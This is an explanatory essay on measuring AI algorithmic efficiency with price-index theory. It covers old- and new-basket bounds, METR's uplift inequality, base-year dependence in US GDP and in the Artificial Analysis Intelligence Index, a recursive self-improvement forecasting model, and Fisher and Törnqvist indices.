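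Homogeneity is the hardest of the assumptions to defend. For households, it implies that a family with 10 percent more to spend buys 10 percent more of everything. Diewert writes that the evidence contradicts this, though he thinks it is probably an acceptable approximation within narrow groups of products. *International Comparisons* (2025), a paper on comparing prices between countries, quotes Deaton and Heston, who call the assumption that all countries share such tastes "falsified by more than 150 years of empirical demand analysis". AI developers probably don't satisfy it either. A developer with a small budget may not attempt agentic work at all, while one with a thousand times as much compute spends heavily on it. The assumption seems reasonable for comparisons across one year but doubtful across ten, because budgets have grown enormously over that time.

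The theorem also assumes that a developer can move compute from one skill to another. This assumption fits inference quite well but fits pre-training badly, because a pre-training run serves several skills at once.

### METR's version for work done with AI

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, applied the same theorem to the question of how much AI speeds up people's work. Working time takes the place of compute and tasks take the place of skills. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI raises productivity, and the inequality becomes:

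*uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks*

Old tasks are what a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, and new tasks are what the same person does once it is. For each set, uplift is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33 percent. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50 percent.

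To get the uplift in value, one has to say what the engineer is after. METR supposes that value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. It rises from √16 = 4 to √32, about 5.7, a gain of 41 percent. In a second example a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
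| Pull requests 2 times faster | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Pull requests 5 times faster | +67% | +124% | +200% |

With the smaller speed-up, the bounds are close enough that either would do as an estimate. With the larger one, accurate measurements of the percentage gain on old tasks and on new tasks differ by a factor of three, even for the same engineer on the same day.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the proof behind METR's inequality and illustrates it with a demand curve, which plots how much of a task people do against the time it takes. When that time falls, the gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Measuring on old tasks replaces this area with a rectangle whose height is the old amount, which is too small because people do more of the task as it takes less time. Measuring on new tasks uses the new amount as the height,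 which is too large.

The rectangle for new tasks can be too large by any factor. The extreme case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", one that people take on only because AI has made it quick. A co-author of *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app in one attempt. The apps would have taken months by hand, so the measured time saving is huge. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth stays modest.

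Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of a discovery that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. The old-basket calculation shows no gain for a household that spent nothing on gold before the discovery. If the household now spends 1 percent of its income on gold gadgets, the new-basket calculation gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, as though the household had become almost twice as rich.

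A skill whose compute share has shot up deserves the same suspicion. In the running example, agentic work has 5 percent of compute at date 0 and 40 percent at date 2, and it supplies 6.4 of the 13.6 in the new-basket multiplier. Some of that may be valuable work that was too expensive before, and some may be gold gadgets. (A skill that the old algorithms couldn't supply at any price has no multiplier to put in the formula at all, which is a separate problem.)

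Even an old-basket figure can be too high if the categories are coarse. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for these tasks by 80 percent. METR suspects that the estimate is too high, although weights from the old mix of tasks would normally make it too low, because each category covers many different jobs and people bring Claude the ones it is best at. The 80 percent saving may not apply to the rest of the category.

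Efficiency indices have the same weakness, since a skill such as reasoning is also a coarse category. Suppose 90 percent of the reasoning compute at date 0 went to everyday questions, which didn't improve, and 10 percent to contest mathematics, which improved 10-fold. The old-basket multiplier for all reasoning is 1 ÷ (0.90 + 0.01), or about 1.1. An index that uses the contest result as the multiplier for reasoning would use 10 instead, and no choice of weights between skills would correct this error.

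Some survey evidence supports the predicted order. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI had changed their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The speed question probably prompts people to think of the tasks they do now, so their answers are close to an uplift on new tasks. Developers in an experiment that METR (2026) described in February also reported attempting different types of task with AI agents, ones that suited AI's strengths.

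The order fits the theorem, but the survey supports it only weakly. People who exaggerate speed more than value would produce the same order without any substitution. Two of the value questions should have given roughly equivalent answers and didn't. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

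### How large the bias is

The gap between the true gain and the basket indices depends on how readily developers replace one skill with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the amount of one skill rises relative to another when its relative compute requirement falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0, developers want the skills in fixed proportions regardless of their compute requirements. At 1, the relative amount rises just enough to keep the compute shares constant, as in METR's example. Above 1, compute shifts toward the skill whose relative requirement has fallen, and economists call the skills substitutes. Below 1, they call them complements.

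If the elasticity is the same for every pair of skills and at every level of cost, a formula that Diewert credits to Lloyd and Moulton gives the true gain from the old shares alone. In terms of multipliers, with *e* for the elasticity, it is:

*true gain = [sum of (old share × multiplier^(e − 1))]^(1 ÷ (e − 1))*

When the elasticity *e* is 0, this is the old-basket formula. At *e* = 1 the exponent involves a division by zero, but as *e* approaches 1 the result approaches a geometric average of the multipliers, weighted by the shares.

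Take two skills that each have half the compute at the start, and let new algorithms leave one unchanged and make the other four times as efficient. The multipliers are 1 and 4:

| Elasticity | New share of the fast skill | Old basket | True gain | New basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
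| No limit | 100% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The old-basket column is the same at every elasticity because its formula does not include what developers do afterwards. At an elasticity of 2, the true gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The fast skill's new share is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent, so the new-basket multiplier is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4. The old basket understates the gain by a factor of about 1.6, and the new basket overstates it by a factor of about 1.4. If substitution is unlimited, developers drop the slow skill altogether and the new basket gives the exact gain.

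In the top row, the skill that improved fourfold ends up with a smaller share of the compute. Suppose an agent has to read one page for every step of reasoning. Each used to take one unit of compute, but a step of reasoning now takes 0.25 units, while reading hasn't improved. Reading has therefore gone from half the compute to 80 percent of it. Some of the compute saved on reasoning has to go into more reading, since extra reasoning is useless without it. Similarly, in Cunningham's formula for the best division of working time, time moves towards the slow task whenever the elasticity is below 1.

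A change in a skill's compute share therefore doesn't show whether the skill is improving. At an elasticity of 0.5, the fast skill's share drops from 50 to 33 percent, but developers' use of it relative to the slow skill doubles. These relative amounts determine which basket gives the larger index. According to the IMF chapter, the old-basket price index normally exceeds the new-basket one, because purchases tend to grow most for the products whose prices have risen least. For multipliers the order reverses, so the new basket normally gives the larger figure, even when compute shares are moving towards the slow skill.

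The elasticity hardly matters when the multipliers are close together. Cunningham calculates that a 1.1-fold speed-up on a task that takes half a person's time raises output by 4.8 to 5.0 percent for any elasticity from 0 to 2. A 5-fold speed-up on a tenth of the person's time raises output by 8.7 percent at an elasticity of 0, by 17.5 percent at 1 and by 40 percent at 2.

Those figures treat the tenth as the share of time before the speed-up. If it is the share afterwards, the gain instead falls as the elasticity rises, from 40 percent at 0 to 8.7 percent at 2.

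The choice of basket matters little for some measured AI skill multipliers and a lot for others. Mertens and colleagues estimated multipliers of 7.5 for general knowledge and 11 for mathematics. With equal old shares and an elasticity of substitution of 2, the old basket gives a gain of 8.9 and the new basket gives 9.6, both close to the true gain of 9.25. With multipliers of 1 and 10, roughly the spread that reasoning training produced across benchmarks, the old basket gives 1.8 and the new basket gives 9.2, while the true gain is 5.5.

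The elasticity between AI skills is still mostly guesswork. Cunningham guesses that tasks done with language models are mostly substitutes for other tasks, because the models speed him up on fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he otherwise wouldn't spend time on. His guess is about one person's working hours and may not apply to a developer's compute. For consumer goods, Diewert describes an estimate by Shapiro and Wilcox, who found that an elasticity of 0.7 brought the Lloyd–Moulton formula closest to an index with up-to-date weights for US prices from 1986 to 1995. This means that American shoppers moved their spending slightly towards things that had become relatively more expensive.

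If the elasticity is constant, it can be calculated from the shares at both dates. In the running example, reasoning and agentic work both have a multiplier of 16 between date 0 and date 2, so they can be treated as one skill here. Their joint share rises from 20 to 80 percent, while text prediction, with a multiplier of 4, falls from 80 to 20. The ratio of the shares rises 16-fold, and the ratio of the multipliers is 4. Since 4² = 16, the elasticity minus 1 is 2, so the elasticity is 3. The Lloyd–Moulton formula then gives √(0.80 × 4² + 0.20 × 16²) = √64 = 8. Under the constant-elasticity assumption, the old basket's 4.7 is therefore too low by a factor of 1.7, and the new basket's 13.6 is too high by the same factor.

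Cunningham warns against trusting a constant elasticity when costs fall a long way. Gold competes with very little at today's price, and it would start to replace steel and bronze only at a hundredth of that price. An elasticity estimated from small price changes would miss this. The remedy is to trace the whole demand curve, which for AI skills would mean knowing how much reasoning developers would have wanted at every cost between the old and the new.

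### When people come to want something else

The calculation that gave 8 assumes that cheaper compute caused the whole shift in shares. Shares also shift when the objective changes, for instance because customers find they like handing work to agents, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Part of the shift in the running example looks like a change of this sort. Between date 0 and date 1, text prediction and agentic work both have a multiplier of 2, so the compute needed for one relative to the other did not change. Under a single elasticity of substitution, the ratio of their compute shares would have stayed at 16 to 1, but it fell to 2.5 to 1. The remaining explanation that involves no change in demand is that agentic work and reasoning are complements, so the 4-fold gain in reasoning made agents more attractive. This is plausible because agents reason at every step, but the shares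 and multipliers cannot confirm it.

Suppose instead that the shares go from 80, 15 and 5 percent to 20, 40 and 40 only because developers' priorities change. The elasticity is 1 at every date, so cheaper compute alone never moves the shares. The true gain over the whole period is then a geometric average of the skills' gains, weighted by the shares. It is 4^0.8 × 16^0.2, or 5.3, by the priorities of date 0, and 4^0.2 × 16^0.8, or 12.1, by those of date 2. Both figures are correct, the first for someone who uses AI the way people did at date 0 and the second for someone who uses it the way people do at date 2.

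The substitution story and the demand story fit exactly the same multipliers and shares. Under the substitution story, the old-basket index has a large bias, 4.7 against a true gain of 8. Under the demand story, the index is only a little below the gain of 5.3 that date 0 users experienced, and it does not estimate the gain for anyone else. It would then be a mistake to call the whole gap between 4.7 and 13.6 substitution bias.

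When the objective changes, the old basket still gives a lower bound for the gain by the old priorities, and the new basket an upper bound for the gain by the new ones, but no single true gain has to lie between them. For households whose tastes have changed, Diewert proposes calculating the gain under each set of tastes and taking the geometric mean, which here is √(5.3 × 12.1), or 8 again. This matches the result under substitution only because the shares happen to swap from 80 and 20 to 20 and 80. Here the 8 is a compromise between two groups of users who would each give a different answer.

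A change in demand towards the slow skill can reverse the order of the bounds. In the earlier example, the two skills have equal old shares and multipliers of 1 and 4. Under a constant objective that is homogeneous of degree one, the slow skill's share can't rise above 80 percent, its share under fixed proportions. If it rises to 90 percent, the new-basket multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, while the old-basket multiplier is still 1.6. The true multiplier would have to be at least 1.6 and at most 1.3, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must have failed. Finding the bounds in the expected order is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because a change in demand towards the fast skill only widens the gap.

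Poor choices can break the bounds too. Suppose the elasticity is 2 but the developer keeps the two skills in their old proportions out of habit. The slow skill then takes 80 percent of the compute, exactly as it would under fixed proportions, and both baskets give 1.6, although the new algorithms would have allowed a gain of 2.5. METR lists several reasons why people's choices might stray from the optimum, including that they act on a perceived speed-up that may differ from the real one and that they spend time on a tool now to be good at it later. AI developers have at least as much reason to invest for later. They may spend compute on agentic training in one year to improve the next year's models, in which case the first year's shares don't reveal what agentic work was worth at the time.

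## How the base year changes the measured trend

The gap between 4.7 and 13.6 in the running example comes from a single comparison, between date 0 and date 2. People who follow an index usually also want the path between those dates, because it shows whether progress is steady or speeding up. A fixed-base index gives a different path for each base date, even if every skill's multiplier is exact, so measured growth depends on the choice of base date. This is called base-year dependence.

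### One set of gains, three trends

The date 0 basket of 80, 15 and 5 units took 100 units of compute at date 0. It takes 80 ÷ 2 + 15 ÷ 4 + 5 ÷ 2 = 46.25 units with the date 1 algorithms and 21.25 with the date 2 algorithms. The gain is therefore 100 ÷ 46.25 = 2.16 in the first step and 46.25 ÷ 21.25 = 2.18 in the second, so progress was steady by this index.

The date 1 basket of 100, 120 and 40 units takes 260 units of compute with the date 0 algorithms, 100 with the date 1 algorithms and 35 with the date 2 algorithms. The gains are therefore 2.60 in the first period and 2.86 in the second, a slight speed-up. The date 2 basket takes 1,360, 520 and 100 units of compute with the same three sets of algorithms, so its gains are 2.62 and 5.20.

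| Basket | Compute at date 0 | Compute at date 1 | Compute at date 2 | Gain, first step | Gain, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 100 | 46.25 | 21.25 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| Date 1 | 260 | 100 | 35 | 2.60 | 2.86 |
| Date 2 | 1,360 | 520 | 100 | 2.62 | 5.20 |

If each step lasts a year, efficiency measured with the date 0 basket doubles about every 11 months throughout. With the date 2 basket, the doubling time falls from 8.7 months to 5.0. The yearly gain doubles, but the doubling time shortens only by a factor of 1.7, so describing progress as "twice as fast" would be an overstatement even with this basket.

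The baskets give different gains for the second step because of agentic work, the only skill whose pace changes. It improves 2-fold in the first step and 8-fold in the second, and its effect on the index depends on its share of the basket's compute when the second step begins. With the date 1 algorithms, that share is 5 percent for the date 0 basket, 20 percent for the date 1 basket and 62 percent for the date 2 basket. In the first step, text prediction and agentic work both improve 2-fold, so only the weight of reasoning matters. That weight is 15 percent in the date 0 basket and 46 or 47 percent in the other two, so those two both give a gain of about 2.6.

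A recent basket gives more weight to the skills that gained most because developers have moved compute towards those skills and because each unit of compute now does more work in them. The agentic work in the date 2 basket would have taken 640 units of compute at date 0, more than six times the total that developers used then. Agentic work therefore has 47 percent of the date 2 basket's weight at date 0, when its actual share of compute was 5 percent.

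Changing the base also changes the gains reported for past years. Suppose an institute publishes this index and, at date 1, reports a gain of 2.16 using the only basket it has. At date 2 it switches to the current basket, and the gain for that same first year becomes 2.62, though nobody has run a new experiment on the old algorithms. If the institute instead keeps 2.16 for the first year and uses the new basket's 5.20 for the second, progress appears to have sped up by a factor of 2.4, more than any single basket shows.

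When skills improve at different constant rates, the measured gain of a fixed basket falls over time even though no skill has slowed. Suppose two skills each start with half the compute, and one improves 2-fold and the other 4-fold in every step. The basket's compute falls from 100 units to 37.5, then 15.6, then 7.0, so the gains are 2.67, 2.40 and 2.22, and they keep falling towards 2. This happens because the faster-improving skill accounts for a shrinking share of the remaining compute, so the total increasingly reflects the slower one. The same effect occurs in the date 0 basket of the running example. If agentic work had improved only 2-fold in both steps, the gain would have dropped from 2.16 to 2.08, but the jump in agentic work to 8-fold was just enough to offset that drop.

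### American GDP and the price of computers

The best-documented case of base-year dependence is US real GDP, the value of the country's output after removing changes in prices. Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency in the Department of Commerce that compiles the figures, valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. The results depended heavily on which year that was. An economist at the Federal Reserve Board, Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated real growth in 1998 with four different bases:

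| Prices of | Real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Computers account for much of this. In the mid-1980s, BEA began to adjust computer prices for quality, which revealed enormous falls in the price of computing power. The computers that Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth so much at 1970 prices that growth in the number of computers dominates the total. Whelan thinks his figures understate the problem, because he divided output into fewer categories than BEA did. With a 1992 base he gets 5.5 percent, whereas BEA's unpublished estimate was 6.6 percent.

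The base year also affected how people interpreted growth in the 1990s. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, growth at fixed prices rose sharply after 1995 and reached 6.6 percent by 1998, while the chained measure rose to just under 4 percent. Many people then believed that information technology had created a "New Economy", and the fixed-weight series made their case look much stronger. Whelan explains that growth in such a series tends to speed up by itself because the goods whose prices fall fastest are usually the ones people buy more of, and at base-year prices those goods make up an ever larger part of the total.

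The direction is the opposite of the one in the running example, where the older base gave slower growth. GDP adds up quantities and holds prices fixed, and old prices make computers expensive, which gives them a large weight. An index of compute requirements holds quantities fixed, and an old basket contains little of the skills that later became cheap. An AI counterpart to real GDP would add up each date's output of skills, valued at the compute that one chosen date's algorithms needed per unit. In the running example it looks like this:

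| Algorithms used to value output | Output at date 0 | Output at date 1 | Output at date 2 | Growth, first step | Growth, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 100 | 260 | 1,360 | 2.60 | 5.23 |
| Date 1 | 46.25 | 100 | 520 | 2.16 | 5.20 |
| Date 2 | 21.25 | 35 | 100 | 1.65 | 2.86 |

Here the oldest base gives the fastest growth, as it does for GDP. Output valued with the date 0 algorithms rises 13.6-fold, which equals the date 2 basket's multiplier because the developers in the example use 100 units of compute at every date. A series for effective compute and a series for efficiency can share a base date and still be biased in opposite directions, so anyone comparing them should check what each one holds fixed.

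BEA used to handle the problem by moving the base year forward every five years. This improved the figures for recent growth, but it made the figures for earlier years worse and led to predictable revisions. Whelan's results for 1990 and 1995 show that a routine change of base in the late 1990s would have cut reported growth by about two percentage points. BEA also found errors in fixed-weighted measures "even during periods close to the base period".

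Whelan also objects that it makes little sense to ask how the value of output would have grown if prices had stayed at their base-year level, which is what a fixed-weight series measures. Americans bought so many computers in 1998 only because computer prices had fallen since 1992, so they could never have made the same purchases at 1992 prices. The date 2 basket, with its 640 units of agentic work, has the same problem.

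In 1996 BEA switched to a chained measure. It calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring periods twice, once with the earlier period's prices and once with the later period's, and takes the geometric mean. Multiplying these growth factors together gives the series. Growth in 1998 therefore depends on prices in 1997 and 1998, not on the choice of base year. BEA described the chained series as significantly more accurate for studying long-term growth, though harder to use. The main difficulty is that the parts no longer add up to the total. Whelan wrote his guide because economists kept subtracting computers from chained GDP as if the parts still added up, and so underestimated growth in the rest of the economy.

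### Base changes in the Artificial Analysis index

Composite indices of AI capability change their base much more often than GDP did. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index that MIRI's essay on catch-up progress used for its score levels. It is a weighted average of test scores rather than a compute multiplier, so its weights apply to points and not to compute. But replacing the tests rewrites the measured trend just as replacing a basket does, and the company did so five times in 2026:

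| Version | Tests that entered | Tests that left |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
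| 5.0, October | HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, a harder CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the original CritPt |

By October, no test from the January version remained in its original form. The September changes alone put 40 percent of the weight on tests that were not in the August version. AA-Briefcase (15 percent) consists of office projects that span several simulated weeks and thousands of files. GDP.pdf (10 percent) covers questions about long professional documents, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10 percent) covers command-line tasks, and AutomationBench-AA (5 percent) covers business tasks across several applications.

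Artificial Analysis (2026) had practical reasons for these changes. Its announcement of version 4.2 described GPQA Diamond as "saturated", meaning that the best models had little room left to improve on it. The company also wanted more private tests, which developers can't train for. It had kept the index unchanged through several large model launches, then decided that the best models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

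The changes gave more weight to agentic tests, in which a model works with tools over many steps. These tests made up 40 percent of version 4.3 and 60 percent of version 5.0. This increase is hard to see from the category names, because the Agents category was renamed Knowledge Work and its share fell from 30 to 25 percent, while new agentic tests were added under Coding and Science.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1, but scored 51 on version 4.3 a month later. In January, the best models had scored 50 or below on version 4.0, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. A plot of the leading published scores would therefore rise from 50 to 63 and then drop to 53 in September, even though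 models kept improving that year. Artificial Analysis avoids this on its own charts by applying each new version to all the models it lists, but a reader who copied figures at different times could be mixing versions.

Even small technical updates can change scores. Version 4.1.1 changed the models that grade the answers and moved one test to a corrected release. Most scores shifted by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

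Lower scores are harmless if everyone knows about the version change, but a change in the measured gap between two models is more serious because people use that gap to judge progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* initially reported "similar performance" for the two on the Intelligence Index, most likely on version 4.1.1, because version 4.2 came out a day after the release. On version 4.2, Astra led by 4 points. By 9 September it led by 6, with a score of 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In about a week, the measured gain from Sol to Astra grew from almost nothing to a clear improvement, although neither model had changed.

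Most of the 6 points come from two components. Astra scored 59 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against Sol's 40, which is worth 1.9 points at a weight of 10 percent. Its hallucination rate was 51 percent against Sol's 92, which adds another 2 points at a weight of 5 percent. But Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks that was dropped from the index a month later. Someone who cares mainly about those tasks could reasonably call Astra a step backwards.

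The same model's score later rose, although the model had not improved. A November copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives it a score of 57 and lists tests that match version 5.0. It is therefore better to quote such a score with its version and date, as Raschka does in *AA Intelligence Index* for a model gallery that uses version 5.0 scores.

### Claims that progress has sped up

A base change can create an apparent acceleration, and it can also exaggerate or hide a real one. In the GDP case, the fixed-weight series exaggerated a real acceleration. Chained growth was well above its early-1990s rate by the late 1990s, but the increase was much smaller than in the fixed-weight series.

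The running example also contains a real acceleration, which Konüs's theorem can bound. Applied to each step separately, with the baskets from that step's two dates, the theorem puts the true gain between 2.16 and 2.60 for the first step and between 2.86 and 5.20 for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, the yearly gain grew by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.4. The date 0 basket doesn't show this acceleration because it applies date 0 weights to the second step, even though agentic work had grown to a fifth of all compute by then.

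If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the shares moved only because people's priorities changed, the gain under date 0 priorities is 2.2 in the first step and 2.4 in the second. Under date 2 priorities, it is 2.6 and then 4.6. An early user who still mostly wants text prediction has therefore barely seen progress speed up, while someone who now hands most work to agents has seen it speed up a lot.

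The tests in AI composites are also not a neutral sample. Artificial Analysis and others add tests that are hard for current models and drop those the models already do well on. On an old set of tests, progress must eventually appear to stop, because scores can't pass 100 percent. On a new set, older models all score close to zero even if they differ in ability, so nearly all the measured progress falls in the recent past. The MIRI essay's author accepted a version of this for agentic tests. A composite with recent tests therefore tends to show acceleration even if the underlying skills improve at a constant pace.

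The choice of base year affects how far we can generalize Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up on three of four measures, the three that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI looked at each measure separately, and the finding seems right for these skills. Whether it holds for AI as a whole depends on how much weight programming and mathematics get, and an index with 2023 weights would give them less than one with 2026 weights. A claim of overall acceleration is much more convincing if it holds under both sets of weights.

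### Growth rates inside a forecasting model

Some models of the future of AI take the growth of algorithmic efficiency as an input, and the choice of base passes into their conclusions. A recent example is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep speeding up their own progress with no growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The condition they arrive at is a product of three terms:

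*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so this term is 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and estimate that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to it, which is a response of 6.5 in the units of the formula. The product exceeds 1 if each point of capability gained raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

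They compare this with progress so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers report that a slightly earlier model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the condition is not met.

The threefold growth in efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues' study of pre-training, so in effect it puts all the weight on text prediction. The paper lists other estimates, and each one moves the threshold. Keeping the remaining assumptions as they are gives:

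| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Threshold per point of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

At 10-fold a year, the threshold falls below the observed 9 percent. That reverses the conclusion, since AI research would already be accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

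There are good reasons to doubt that. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity figure very likely too high. With a twofold gain, the top of the range that METR's survey found for the value of people's work, the observed response is only about 4 percent per point, below even the lowest threshold. The 10-fold rate also fits badly with the rest of the calculation. It alone would add 15 points a year to the capability index. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after 3.7 Sonnet and was 16 points ahead, so almost none of that gain would have come from more training compute. The 10-fold estimate probably reflects a different mix of skills from the capability index, and a model that combines an efficiency rate and a capability measure based on different mixes will be inconsistent.

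The assumption of steady growth has the same weakness. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives the exact return to research only if efficiency grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this is reasonable because past progress has been smooth. They also offer a simple measure, the training time needed to match the text prediction of the 2019 model GPT-2, which has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. But this series is an extreme case of a fixed base, because it follows one early skill at one early level. In the running example, progress is also perfectly smooth when measured with the date 0 basket, but far from steady when measured with the date 2 basket.

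One of their variants reproduces the built-in slowdown of an old basket. A system needs two processes, and its total compute is the sum of what each uses, so 1 ÷ *A* = 1 ÷ *A*₁ + 1 ÷ *A*₂, where *A* is overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI research improves only the second process. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, then stalls as the unimproved process comes to use almost all the compute. This is the old-basket formula with fixed amounts of each process. If developers can replace the unimproved process with the improved one, the stall comes later or not at all, so how long the rapid growth lasts depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

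Research effort, which is in the denominator of the return to research, is also an index. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants, weighting each by its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When one input grows that fast, the result depends heavily on the date of the weights. Suppose researchers and experimental compute triple in a year while compute for AI assistants grows 100-fold. If assistants account for 1 percent of spending at the start of the year and 10 percent at the end, research effort grows 3.1-fold with the starting weights and 4.3-fold with the ending weights. Switching to the ending weights raises the threshold from 16 to 20 percent, even though efficiency still triples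 every year. Both weights are assumptions, because no laboratory publishes what it spends on AI assistants for research.

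## Fisher and Törnqvist indices

A fixed-base index is limited because its weights come from a single date. An analyst who knows the compute shares at two dates can use both sets. The Fisher index averages the old-basket and new-basket multipliers, and the Törnqvist index averages the shares.

### Both formulas on the running example

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two basket indices:

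*Fisher multiplier = √(old-basket multiplier × new-basket multiplier)*

Between date 0 and date 2 the old basket gives 4.7 and the new basket 13.6, so the Fisher multiplier is √64, or 8.0.

An ordinary average of the two basket indices would be 9.2, but it gives inconsistent results when the same change is measured backwards. Going from date 2 to date 0, the indices are 1/13.6 and 1/4.7, and their ordinary average is about 1/7.0. Efficiency would then rise 9.2-fold in one direction and fall only 7.0-fold in the other. The geometric mean gives 8 and 1/8, which are reciprocals, as the time reversal test requires. The Dutch economist Pierson proposed this test in 1896, according to Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*. Arthur Bowley suggested the geometric mean formula in 1899, and Irving Fisher made it famous in 1922 as his "ideal" index.

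The Törnqvist index multiplies the skill multipliers together, after raising each to the power of its average share:

*Törnqvist multiplier = product of (multiplier ^ average of old and new share)*

In the running example, the average shares are 50 percent for text prediction, 27.5 percent for reasoning and 22.5 percent for agentic work. The result is 4^0.5 × 16^0.275 × 16^0.225 = 2 × 4 = 8.0. This is also the geometric mean of the 5.3 and 12.1 we found earlier for users with date 0 and date 2 priorities.

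The exact agreement is a coincidence, because text prediction and the other two skills happen to swap shares here. When two groups of skills do this, both formulas reduce to the geometric mean of the groups' multipliers, √(4 × 16). If text prediction had instead ended at 30 percent and the other skills at 35 percent each, Fisher would give 7.64 and Törnqvist 7.46, while the gain under a constant elasticity of substitution would be 7.35. These values are still close together compared with the 4.7 and 12.4 that the two baskets give.

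### Exact and superlative indices

The Lloyd–Moulton formula also gives a single figure, but it needs the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured for AI skills. *Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) develops a method that doesn't require this elasticity. Diewert calls an index exact for a type of preferences if it equals the true gain for anyone who has those preferences and chooses optimally. The Fisher index is exact for a broad type of preferences, and the proof is short.

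Let *c* be the least compute that produces one unit of value. If value is homogeneous, the true gain is the old *c* divided by the new *c*. Suppose *c*² is a weighted sum of the products of each pair of skills' compute requirements, including the square of each requirement. With three skills, the sum has six separate weights, which determine how readily a developer replaces any skill with any other.

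A developer that uses as little compute as possible has a basket that follows from *c*. The amount of a skill in one unit of value equals the rate at which *c* rises with that skill's compute requirement. Working this out at both dates gives:

*old-basket multiplier = (old c)² ÷ X*

*new-basket multiplier = X ÷ (new c)²*

*X* is the same weighted sum, with one requirement in each pair taken from the old date and the other from the new. Multiplying the two lines cancels *X* and leaves (old *c*)² ÷ (new *c*)². The square root of this is the true gain. The six weights affect both basket indices, but the analyst does not need to know them.

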